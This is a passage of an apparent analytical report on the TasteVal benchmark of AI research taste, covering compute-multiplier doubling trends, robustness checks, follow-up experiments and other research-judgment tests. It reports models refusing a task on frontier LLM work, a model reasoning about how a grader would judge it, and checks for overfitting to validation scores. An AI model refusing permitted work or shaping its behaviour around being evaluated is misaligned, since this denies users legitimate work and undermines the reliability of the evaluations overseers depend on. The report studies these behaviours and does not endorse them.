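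The uncertain date is probably also why the median doubling time across the draws is 2.7 months, slightly shorter than the headline 3.0 months. If the recent period starts at GPT-5.4, which scored unusually low, the line has to rise more steeply to reach the September models.

The bootstrap redraws tasks and runs but always uses the same 17 models, so it doesn't measure how the doubling time would have differed if the companies had released slightly better or worse ones. The scatter of the eleven recent models around their line gives a rough estimate of this uncertainty. A standard regression interval based on that scatter runs from about 2.2 to 4.4 months, which is no wider than the published one. The bootstrap also keeps the reference curves for the experts, GPT-4 and Opus 5.0 fixed in every draw. If the best human on a task was unusually lucky, the published interval would not reflect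 that, though the luck would affect the level of the multipliers more than their growth.

The method also treats the eight tasks as a random sample of the work that matters. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks, choosing problems that fit on one chip and could be scored quickly and reliably. The interval shows how the fitted doubling time might vary with other tasks of that kind, but not with different kinds of task.

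### Changing the analysis

Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the analysis with one choice changed at a time, using 1,000 draws for each variation. The median doubling time since the break was always between 2.5 and 3.0 months, compared with 2.7 in the main analysis.

The most revealing test leaves out the two newest models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. A short trend can depend on its last few points, and these are two of the three highest. Without them, the series ends three weeks sooner, with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The median doubling time then rises to 3.0 months, and the share of draws with a statistically significant break falls to 82%, compared with at least 91% in all the other tests. So the fast growth was already visible before the last two releases, but they strengthen the evidence for a break.

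Another test replaces the two separate lines with one continuous line that bends at the break. The separate lines don't meet in the simple fits, where the early one reaches about 0.13 on December 11 and the recent one starts at about 0.20. Part of the improvement is therefore a jump when GPT-5.2 came out, 17 days after Opus 4.5. A continuous line has to account for this jump with its slope, which makes it steeper and shortens the median doubling time to 2.5 months.

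The references and the computing budget also have little effect on the fitted doubling time. Trusting each reference over a wider range, from 0.02 to 5, gives a median of 3.0 months. Shorter budgets give longer doubling times, but these stay inside the published interval for budgets of 10 hours or more.

These checks show that the result doesn't depend on a particular statistical choice, but they all use the same eight tasks and the same runs of the same models. A second set of tasks, with new experts, would be a far harder test of the 3.0-month figure than any reanalysis of the existing data.

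### The refused task

Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one task. Jaffe and Sherburn treat these refusals as missing data, so the figures for both models are averages over the other seven tasks. This could have inflated the averages if models tend to do badly on the missing task.

The missing task had almost no effect. When every model and the experts were scored on the same seven tasks, Opus 5.5's multiplier fell from 2.30 to 2.25 and Fable 5.1's fell from 1.72 to 1.68.

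Counting refusals as failures would have changed the result much more. A failed task counts as 0.01 on the performance multiplier, so a single failure would cut Opus 5.5 from 1.14 to about 0.63. Leaving the refused task out makes sense for forecasts of recursive self-improvement, because they concern a laboratory using its own models, and the laboratory could presumably remove restrictions it had imposed on customers. Counting the refusal as a failure would make more sense for measuring the value to outside customers, who get no benefit from a model's taste when it refuses the work.

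The tasks are secret, so outsiders can't easily tell what prompted the refusals. Anthropic's release notes list "frontier_llm" as a category of refusal, alongside "bio", which suggests that its models decline some requests about building advanced language models. Jaffe and Sherburn left Fable 5.0, the frontier model that preceded Fable 5.1, out of TasteVal because it refused often on most of the tasks. If Anthropic's future models refuse more of this work, the public versions will become harder to place on the trend, regardless of what the company's own staff can do with them.

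### Final scores over the same period

The rough check also gives a figure close to the performance multiplier's doubling time of 14.6 months. The multiplier rose by 0.7 of a doubling in the 9.4 months from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, or about 13 months per doubling.

For the performance multiplier, a single line has an R-squared of 0.83, almost the same as the 0.82 that Jaffe and Sherburn call a poor fit for the compute multiplier. But two lines improve the fit less for the performance multiplier. *F* again peaks on December 11, 2025, but only at 7.2. About 12% of the artificial series without a break produced a peak at least that high (p = 0.12), so Jaffe and Sherburn keep the single trend.

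This result doesn't prove that final scores haven't accelerated. An *F* of 7.2 with this many models would have easily passed the usual 5% threshold if Jaffe and Sherburn had fixed the date in advance. It fails because they scanned for the best-fitting date, which raises the *F* needed to pass. The compute multiplier points to the same date, but it comes from the same runs, so it isn't independent confirmation.

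Splitting the performance multiplier at that date anyway gives doubling times of about 28 months before and 11 months after. Both come from the same kind of simple fit as before, and the first is very uncertain because GPT-4 and o1 both scored 0.22. So final scores may well have started to improve faster in December 2025, but even then they would be doubling only about once every 11 months. The gap between the two measures would remain large, though diminishing returns in the experts' runs could partly explain it.

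Jaffe and Sherburn also varied the analysis of this measure, but the median doubling time stayed well above three months. It ranged from 11.9 to 14.7 months, compared with 13.5 in the unchanged bootstrap.

### Models released since

Several newer models could extend the series. The software version tracker endoflife.date (2026) lists the releases of GPT-6.1 Sol on September 29 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on November 9. As of early December 2026, P-Zero Research doesn't appear to have published TasteVal results for any of them.

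The simple fit to the recent trend, extended forward, predicts a compute multiplier of about 2.6 for a frontier model released on Fable 5.2's date and about 2.7 for one released on GPT-6.2 Astra's date. If growth had fallen back to the earlier 14-month doubling time right after Opus 5.5, the expected multiplier for both would be about 1.9. With intervals as wide as those for the current models, one or two new results couldn't be enough to distinguish these possibilities. By late June 2027, a typical frontier model would be at about 15 on the fast trend and below 3 on the slow one, a difference that should be detectable even with eight tasks.

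## What the follow-up experiments show about the improvement

Researchers objected to TasteVal on the day it came out. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT who works on AI alignment, said the test measures optimising a metric. David Pfau, a machine learning researcher, rejected its definition of taste.

The test's design gives some support to both. Every task has a number to improve, and the Researcher sees a new validation score after each submission. A model could do well by trying many small changes and keeping those that raised the score, without understanding why they worked. Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of experimental taste would include this, since it counts anything that gets a better score out of the same H100 hours.

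Part of the disagreement is about what "taste" means. It can mean a sense of which questions are worth asking, which TasteVal leaves out by design. It can also mean agreeing with experienced researchers about which proposals are good, which Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured for AI safety research in *TASTE*. Forecasters can instead ask whether the ability that grew so fast on TasteVal would also save computing in a laboratory, where researchers rarely have such a clean score to work towards. Hadfield-Menell's objection directly concerns this question, and several of the TasteVal study's further experiments test parts of the objection.

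### Hiding the score

Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" variants of four tasks, in which the Researcher has no validation set, receives no validation scores and can't see the scoring function. The instructions mention a held-out score without explaining how it works, but are detailed enough that success shouldn't depend on luck. Two Anthropic models attempted each variant six times.

| Model | Compute multiplier, score visible (95% interval) | Compute multiplier, score hidden (95% interval) | Share kept (95% interval) |
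|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.85) | 0.54 (0.23 to 1.34) | 49% (19 to 104) |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 (0.06 to 0.28) | 0.057 (0.021 to 0.16) | 40% (13 to 110) |

Both models lost at least half of their multiplier, so the objection has some merit. Much of what TasteVal measures seems to depend on having a clear signal to follow. But Opus 5.0 still reached 0.54 compared with experts who could see their scores throughout. The experts never attempted the messy variants and would presumably have done worse on them too, so Jaffe and Sherburn treat 0.54 as a lower bound on how the model would compare with people under the same conditions.

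In almost every run, both models responded by building their own evaluation set. Opus 5.0 often built its set from public datasets that matched its guess about the held-out data. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the test score poorly.

The published example task, selecting web text in nine languages, shows why the choice of evaluation set can matter. The pool is raw web text, full of menus, cookie notices and spam, while the test set is filtered, high-quality text. A Researcher who took an evaluation set straight from the pool would reward a model for predicting cookie notices. Deciding what to measure is part of research judgment, and the newer model was better at it. But the messy variants still have a right answer that somebody else chose, so they don't test whether a model would notice that a whole line of work is pursuing the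 wrong goal.

The experiment is better evidence about the multiplier's level than about its growth. If hiding the score halves every model's multiplier, the trend line moves down by one doubling and its slope stays the same. At the recent rate, models would reach any given level about three months later.

The results are consistent with this. Opus 5.0 came out eight months after Opus 4.5. Its multiplier on these four tasks was 8 times that of Opus 4.5 with the score visible and about 9.5 times with it hidden. Those ratios correspond to doubling times of about 2.7 and 2.5 months.

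Four tasks are too few to establish that the two rates match, or even that hiding the score lowers performance. The average over tasks is a geometric mean, so a 16-fold drop on one task would halve it with no change on the other three. Both intervals for the share kept extend past 100%, so they are consistent with no loss. A rough calculation from those intervals gives hidden-score growth of about 2.4-fold to 37-fold over the eight months, which corresponds to a doubling time between about six months and a month and a half. This calculation treats the two models' errors as independent and the visible 8-fold growth as exact. The true range is probably narrower because both models faced the same tasks, but it could still include a trend much slower than the published one.

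### Whether the gains are real

Someone who tries many submissions and keeps the one with the best validation score will tend to pick a lucky one, and its test score will then be lower than expected. To look for this typical symptom of optimising a metric too hard, Jaffe and Sherburn measured the difference between the validation and test scores of each official submission, and how far its test score fell short of the best in the same run.

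Both figures were smallest for the weakest and strongest models, and substantially larger for those in between. The weakest models may have had little to overfit because their submissions improved so little. For the strongest, the small differences suggest that their improvements carry over to unseen data. This addresses the objection that the models are exploiting noise in the validation score. But the validation and test sets come from the same source and measure the same things, so the result doesn't address the broader objection that improving a given score is only a small part of research.

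### Known methods in new combinations

The novelty experiment addresses the broader charge more directly. Jaffe and Sherburn had Anthropic's Fable 5.0 sort 540 official submissions by how much in them was new. It had web access to search the literature and up to 100 turns for each submission. The sample had 30 submissions from each of 18 models, drawn equally from the model's worst, middling and best runs. It excluded GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which almost never marked a submission as official. The last column shows Fable 5.0's labels for the experts' submissions.

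| Class | What the submission does | Share of experts' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe or an obvious standard approach, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | Combines published components in a way that nobody has published, using each much as it was | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
| Invented | Contains at least one structural component that isn't in the literature | 0% |

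Most model submissions were Tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and Composed in every band above that. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. No earlier model had more than one among its 30 submissions. None of the 540 submissions was Invented. A search of about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, including experiments that failed or were rejected, also found none.

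So the better runs did more than adjust settings. Combining published components well requires knowing the literature and judging which parts will work together, which is closer to ordinary research than a sweep over learning rates. But the sample can't show that combining components caused the better results, because more capable models may both combine more and score higher for other reasons.

Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the progress on TasteVal mainly to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods. They largely agree with their critic on this point.

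The experts also invented nothing. They set the standard, a multiplier of 1, by tuning, combining and occasionally modifying, so the models' lack of invention doesn't distinguish them from the experts. The human sample has only about two dozen submissions, so the 8% that were Modified amount to two. The experts' true rate of invention could be as high as one in nine and still leave none in a sample that small. The conditions also discourage invention, because with 40 hours on one chip, combining proven parts is safer than building a new component that may never work.

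Clark's view in May was that even an uncreative AI could improve itself. The TasteVal results are good evidence for this, because models overtake experts by recombining published methods. The results give much less support to his view in October that the creativity gap was closing, since the only sign of greater originality is the rise in Modified submissions from the newest models.

### Predicting an experiment's result

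Jaffe and Sherburn also tested how well models predict experimental results, since good predictions reduce the number of experiments needed. The test covered the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. People proposed some of the experiments, and models proposed the rest. For each prediction, the model received the task, a description of the experiment, and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores.

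A miss of 0.01 is small in a run whose scores are jumping around and large in one that has nearly settled. The error measure therefore scales each miss by how much the run's scores had been changing:

$$e = \min\left(\frac{|\text{predicted score} - \text{actual score}|}{\text{average change between earlier scores}},\ 2\right)$$

If scores changed by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a guess that was off by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5. The cap of 2 keeps a few wild guesses from dominating the average.

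Always predicting the run's last score gives an average error of 0.608, and always predicting its best score so far gives 0.561. No predictor could reach zero error, because the same experiment scores slightly differently each time it is run. To estimate this noise, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They found that even a predictor who knew each experiment's true average score would have an error of 0.211. The real limit is a little higher, because the reruns don't capture differences in how the Coder might implement the same description.

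The models have closed half of the gap between the last-score rule and this limit, which puts their error at about 0.41. They have closed about 43% of the gap when it is measured from the better of the two simple rules. The fitted curve reaches 90% in October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031. Jaffe and Sherburn fixed the curve's end point at the noise limit in advance, so it must level off there. The interval also treats the four tasks as fixed, so it excludes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, the largest source of error elsewhere in the study.

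The prediction error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, which is slow compared with the rise in the compute multiplier. At that rate, the error would have fallen by only 0.04 between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, while the multiplier rose 8-fold. Better prediction may have contributed little to that rise, or small improvements in prediction may save a lot of computing, much as small gains in final score do. The experiment can't show which is true because there is no fixed way to convert a change in prediction error into a change in the compute multiplier.

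Predicting an exact score is also harder than choosing what to run, which often only requires knowing which of two ideas is better. The models were compared only with simple rules, so the result doesn't show whether experts would predict better than the models.

### How the experts worked differently

The strongest human experts handled noise more carefully than the models did. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, these experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between repeats of the same setup. Later they ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. If identical runs differ by 0.01, a gain of 0.005 from one run could easily be luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than experts at deciding whether a result means anything.

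Experts also typically made one change per experiment, while Fable 5.1 bundled several training runs together. A bundle can still isolate the effect of each change if each run changes only one thing, but the Researcher plans the later runs before seeing the earlier results. Fable 5.1 rarely abandoned an idea partway through, and when it cancelled an experiment, it was usually because of a bug.

| Average per run | Experiments proposed | Rejected by the monitor | Cancelled by the Researcher |
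|---|---|---|---|
| Best expert on each task | 48.8 | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| Opus 5.5 | 23.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Fable 5.1 | 23.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The experts proposed about twice as many experiments as the leading models and cancelled 11% of their experiments, while Fable 5.1 cancelled under 3%. They also monitored the work more closely. TasteVal has a "Liaison", an AI model that answers the Researcher's questions about what the Coder is doing. Every expert used it, asking a median of 28 questions per run. Models used it in only 69% of their runs, asking a median of 4 questions in those runs.

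Surprisingly, the models use computing more efficiently than the best experts even though their experimental habits are weaker. One reason may be that Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to have little noise in the scoring, so carelessness about noise does less harm. On the four tasks in the prediction experiment, noise was only about a fifth as large as the typical change between consecutive scores, and most changes of that size would have been real. Such carelessness matters more late in a run, when the remaining gains are small, and it would matter more in research with noisier results. Fixing these habits is also an obvious way for the models to improve.

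Newer models are better than older ones at making progress throughout a run. After hour 30, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still improved the test score of their chosen submission, compared with 21% for GPT-5. Older models such as o1 often failed to get much beyond their first working solution and spent the remaining hours adjusting its settings.

Some runs also contain signs that the model was considering how it would be judged. Fable 5.1 discussed a "grader" or "verifier", separate from the task's own scoring program, in about half of the 16 runs reviewed. This mostly made it more cautious. When it was unsure what a grader would allow, it followed the stricter reading of the rules, and in one run it weighed a modest gain against the risk of disqualification. A review of 16 GPT-6 Astra runs found no statements showing that the model knew it was being tested. Fable 5.1 did most of the reading for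 both reviews, so their findings are preliminary.

### More thinking between experiments

An experiment can run for hours, and a model may spend most of that time waiting. Jaffe and Sherburn built a version of their setup that doesn't let the Researcher go idle until either the current experiment has finished or the Researcher has written 200,000 tokens since the last one. They ran it with Opus 5.0 on six tasks.

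The extra thinking raised the compute multiplier 1.38-fold (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18), equivalent to about 1.4 months of progress on the recent trend. The interval includes 1, so the gain could be due to chance, though the multiplier also rose with each step up in Opus 5.0's ordinary reasoning settings.

The model's behaviour changed more visibly. It often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and listed the conditions under which it would stop early. It also searched the literature much more widely. It cancelled 3.4 experiments per run, compared with 1.25 for Opus 5.0 in the standard setup. The model therefore seems able to adopt some of the experts' good habits when it has to spend more time thinking.

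The total cost of a run rose by 53%. At TasteVal's prices the extra spending isn't worth it, because a 1.38-fold gain saves only about $28 of the $100 that 40 H100 hours cost. It would be worth it for a laboratory whose experiments cost far more than the models that plan them. The thinking also uses chips that TasteVal doesn't count, so some of the growth in the compute multiplier may reflect newer models thinking more during a run.

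### One agent doing both jobs

Separating the Researcher from the Coder could hide some of a model's ability, because a researcher who reads the code and watches the logs may notice things that a report leaves out. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn let Opus 4.8 do both jobs on all eight tasks, with the same limit of 40 H100 hours.

Using a single agent made almost no difference. Its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for Opus 4.8 as a Researcher directing a separate Coder. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two ranges from the single agent being 40% less efficient to 45% more efficient. The comparison also isn't exact, because the single agent used a higher reasoning setting than the Coder normally does.

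The single agent trained about three times as many models and scored its work about half as often. It was also slightly more likely to chase noise in the validation score. The extra training runs didn't help, which is some evidence against the crudest version of the metric-optimising objection, that success on TasteVal comes mainly from making as many attempts as possible. The single agent was cheaper, though, at $101 per run for AI models compared with $190.

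The result covers one model and can't be extended to the experts, who also had to work through the Coder. Many of them may be used to writing their own code. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiment descriptions in an average run by the best expert on a task, about ten times as many as for the leading models. Three quarters of the rejections of human proposals were for leaving out necessary details.

The experts learned quickly, and their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 H100 hours than in the first 10. Rejected experiments use no H100 hours, and no expert ran out of the 120 hours of ordinary time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't see clear evidence that the setup held people back. But nobody has measured what the same experts would achieve by working on the code directly. If they would do better, every model's multiplier is too high by about the same factor.

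### Biases in the level and in the rate

Jaffe and Sherburn list eight features of TasteVal that could mislead, and sort them by whether each mainly affects the level of the compute multiplier or how fast it grows.

| Feature | Mainly affects | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Small tasks on one chip, with quick and easy scoring | Level | Too high |
| A clean score to follow, and no coordination with others | Level | Too high |
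| Little work on getting the best out of the models | Level | Too low |
| Far less money spent on each model run than on each expert | Level | Too low |
| No measure of how well models pick problems | Rate | Too fast |
| Progress so far from tuning and adapting known methods | Rate | Too fast |
| One experiment at a time on one chip | Rate | Too slow |
| Laboratories may not yet train models for experimental taste | Rate | Too slow |

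The difference in spending is the easiest to overrate. An average expert run cost $9,123, mostly in salary, which would pay for about 32 runs by Opus 5.5. But 32 runs would also use 32 times as many H100 hours, and the compute multiplier is supposed to measure how well a Researcher economises on H100 hours. The money could instead go towards more thinking, but the one experiment on this so far found a modest and uncertain gain. Cheap models matter a great deal to a laboratory's budget, but they don't show that the compute multiplier is much too low.

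Better tools could further improve the models' performance. Jaffe and Sherburn used a minimal setup for the Researcher and kept Opus 4.8 as the Coder, and stronger models have come out since. A better Coder would presumably help the experts too, so its effect on the comparison between models and experts is hard to predict.

However, the clean tasks probably make the models look too good. METR lists 16 factors that make a task messy in the way real work is. Jaffe and Sherburn scored TasteVal's tasks themselves and got an average of 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for the tasks behind METR's original time horizons. They add that the factors TasteVal lacks are among the most important in frontier research.

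Two of the four biases in the rate concern what TasteVal measures. It leaves out problem selection, and it measures serial rather than parallel computing, so the growth it finds may differ from the growth that matters to a laboratory. The other two concern future growth and don't change what has been measured since December 2025. If models have improved mainly by tuning and adapting known methods, growth may slow once further gains require something new. It may speed up if laboratories start training for taste directly.

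There is more evidence for the possible slowdown, because the novelty labels show that little of the progress came from original ideas. TasteVal's tasks allow scores well above the experts', so models won't soon run out of things to improve. But they may run out of published components that are easy to combine, and the leading models have already gone further than the experts did with the same kind of material.

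Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge in general terms that a bias in the level can also bias the rate. Clean scoring affects only the level if it helps every generation of models by the same factor. But if models are improving fastest where success is easy to check, clean scoring helps each new release more, and the 3.0-month doubling time is too short for research where success is hard to check. The messy variants are the only part of the study that tests this, and two models and four tasks are too few to rule it out.

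## Other tests of research judgment

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and normally a score to improve. Other recent tests omit the problem, the score, or both, so they help in judging how far the TasteVal result extends. They differ in what counts as a right answer.

Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two research proposals. It could ask experienced researchers which they prefer, which is quick, but their preferences can be wrong. Later, it could check which idea other scientists cited or took up. This shows what the field did, but it also depends on fashion and on who the authors were. The most direct test is for someone to run both and compare the results, though somebody still has to decide how much each result matters.

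A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. For example, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites research in which experts comparing ideas blind rated language models' ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the models' advantage disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out.

### Preferences of experts

TASTE tests whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each question's proposals, first alone and then in pairs that discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

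Baig and colleagues checked how reliable the preferences were by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair. Two researchers in the same pair who had only persuaded each other would therefore not raise the agreement rate.

| Preferences included | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 49% |
| Only those held with "strong" confidence | 59% | 68% |

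Discussion alone didn't help, and confidence alone helped only a little. Agreement was clearly better than chance only with both together, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons. The discussion transcripts suggest why talking has limits. About 17% of disagreements arose because one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation can fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently.

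The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher with strong confidence scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of these choices. To estimate agreement, they mostly had to combine one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

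The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Nearly all of the other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points.

Part of the gap has little to do with research judgment. Models often focused on how well a proposal answered the original question, even though the instructions asked both people and models not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues hid the original question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

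Readers challenged the comparison with humans when the results came out. One pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgments, and that they agreed more often than chance only after doing so. One of TASTE's authors accepted both points and said it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other. The author also argued that a good reasoning model should be able to make better use of extra thinking time than of a staged discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more thinking, but it was the only model that gained in both of the test's formats.

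Another reader thought neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had been given enough to work with. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little before answering and couldn't search the web. So TASTE compares quick opinions, whereas a laboratory would presumably think for longer before committing months of work.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) also used expert preferences, but asked about each study's question and design separately. Hall and Myers showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, then had them propose studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing the proposals' source.

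The graders preferred GPT-4's research designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the models released since January 2026 beat Snyder on design, but most still lost on the importance of the question. This is weaker evidence than it seems that models are worse at choosing problems than at designing studies. The human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better, so it's unclear what a model would have to do to win. The standard was also unusually high for questions, since highly cited papers tend to ask ones that many people care about, and perhaps low for designs, since many of Snyder's are decades old.

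### Citations and later research

*TastyBench*, from December 2025, took 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models' reasoning and ranked them by how fast they gained citations over their first 15 months. Models read a short description of each paper's approach, without its results, and chose between pairs. *TastyBench* then compared the ranking produced by these choices with the citation ranking.

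Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. These models are a year old, and nobody tested humans on the same task, so the result is weak evidence of how today's models compare with researchers. Citations also partly reflect an author's reputation and access to computing power, which a description of the idea doesn't reveal.

Later work suggests that models can learn to predict citations. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on citations to judge papers. Its benchmark has 696,758 pairs of papers, matched by field and date. The judge improved with more data and a larger model, and it also worked on later papers and on fields it hadn't trained on. So the poor results on *TastyBench* may be partly due to a lack of training for this task. But predicting which of two finished papers will get more citations is easier than coming up with the idea for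 either.

A reader of *TastyBench* suggested a different test, which would give a model the state of a field at some date, ask it for new research topics, and compare them with what the field published next. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar test in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of the agents' proposals with 11,566 papers from January to August 2026.

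To compare ideas, a language model first divides each paper or proposal into five parts: the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. For each 2026 paper, the five most similar proposals then go to another model, which decides part by part whether any of them matches. Rare matches count for more. If *p* is the share of human papers that match another human paper on some part, the weight of that part is

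$$w = -\log_2 p$$

In machine learning systems, which covers ways to train and run models efficiently, 28% of the papers match another paper on the problem and 4% match on the approach. The weights are therefore about 1.8 for the problem and 4.6 for the approach, so matching an approach counts about two and a half times as much as matching a problem.

Zhong and colleagues measured the human level by how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. On average, the agents reached 18% of that level on ideas and 26% on the literature they cited. The table shows the share of papers on machine learning systems that had a match on each part when each agent started from an assigned topic.

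| Source of the match | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 28.3% | 42.6% | 4.0% | 7.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10.0% | 20.3% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.8% | 3.0% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The agents did much better on broad directions. In research on automating science, DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents that could read each other's earlier proposals covered most of the tasks and methods in the human papers, and about half of the task-method combinations. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is turning a known direction into a concrete approach. But the table shows that the agents were also far behind on specific problems. Knowing that a field works on faster inference, for example, is much easier than finding a particular obstacle that its researchers will soon try to remove.

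A proposal that doesn't match the paper's approach can still be sensible. One 2026 paper addressed delays in models made up of many "experts", only a few of which work at a time. The delays come from loading the right experts into memory, and the paper's solution was to train the model to reuse recently loaded ones. One AI proposal was to predict which experts the model would need next and load them early. That counts as a miss on the approach, although it addresses the same delay.

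Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On a scale of 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was largest for expected success, where the proposals averaged 50 and the papers 71. It was wider still for proposals that matched no paper, which suggests that most of these weren't good ideas the field had overlooked. However, the reviewers labeled 86% of the AI proposals and 39% of the papers as AI-generated, so recognizing or guessing the source could have influenced their ratings.

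The matching score is a poor guide to progress. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from reviewers. The other models were mostly small or cheap, and none is among the leaders on TasteVal. Zhong and colleagues say that a high score doesn't imply good research, since it measures only whether models predict what people go on to do.

### The next step in a real project

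*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) distinguishes predicting what a field will do from deciding what to do next in one's own project. Anthropic tested the second skill on records from January to March 2026, in which its own researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems such as finding out why a training run kept crashing.

Anthropic picked 129 moments in research sessions when the researcher had taken a detour that delayed the work. Claude models saw the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

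In every one of these cases the researcher had chosen badly, so the figures don't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next step was strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. This is some evidence that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude's suggestions.

Together, the two sets allow a rough calculation. If a share *f* of all decisions were like the detours and the rest were like the strong steps, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win overall at a rate of

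$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

This reaches 50% only when *f* is about 0.68, so the model would match the researchers only if they went astray in about two thirds of their decisions. Real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that belong in neither group, and nobody has reported results for those.

### Running every proposed experiment

Kanke used experimental results as the standard. Six models each read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026 and proposed five small experiments per paper that might show whether a larger study was worthwhile. Each model did this once alone and once as a team of copies. The model set a threshold for each experiment in advance, estimated the probability of passing it, and ranked the five experiments for each paper. Separate AI agents then tried to run all 415 experiments and completed 412.

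Running the low-ranked experiments matters because researchers rarely find out what their rejected ideas would have shown. Three AI auditors judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Models often proposed the same idea. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same check of a correctness argument.

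It is unclear whether the models were good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But the top choice did only 3 percentage points better than the experiment the model wrote down first (95% interval −8 to 15).

The models' forecasts were more accurate than a baseline forecast based only on how often other experiments passed. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the experiment passed its threshold, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. The models scored 0.192 and the baseline scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the short descriptions of the experiments did about equally well, so the extra reading and searching didn't measurably improve the forecasts.

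These results are especially relevant because the six models include Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the three best models on TasteVal. The contrast may arise because a TasteVal Researcher sees each result before choosing the next experiment, while Kanke's models had to rank all five in advance. Models may have improved much more at learning from results than at predicting them. That would fit Jaffe and Sherburn's finding that models have improved slowly at predicting scores.

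The two tests also rank the models differently. Of the 70 experiments GPT-6 Astra proposed, 42 went beyond the paper and weren't obvious, compared with 10 of Opus 5.5's 65, yet Opus 5.5 has the higher compute multiplier. Kanke had no human participants, though, so researchers might have ranked their own ideas no better. AI models also supplied all the quality ratings, and the auditors gave theirs after seeing the results.

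### Whether any of these tests shows a trend

| Test | Models | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Baig and colleagues | 19, from October 2025 to July 2026 | No clear change, with nearly all scores close to chance |
| Hall and Myers | 19, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2 | Designs overtook Snyder's in 2026, but most models' questions didn't |
| Anthropic | 9, from Claude 3 Haiku to Mythos Preview | From 51% to 64% in five months, on detours only |
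| Zhong and colleagues | 6, from April 2025 to September 2026 | Older models matched more human ideas |
| Kanke | 6, all tested in October 2026 | None measured |
| *TastyBench* | Leading models of late 2025 and some weaker ones | None measured |

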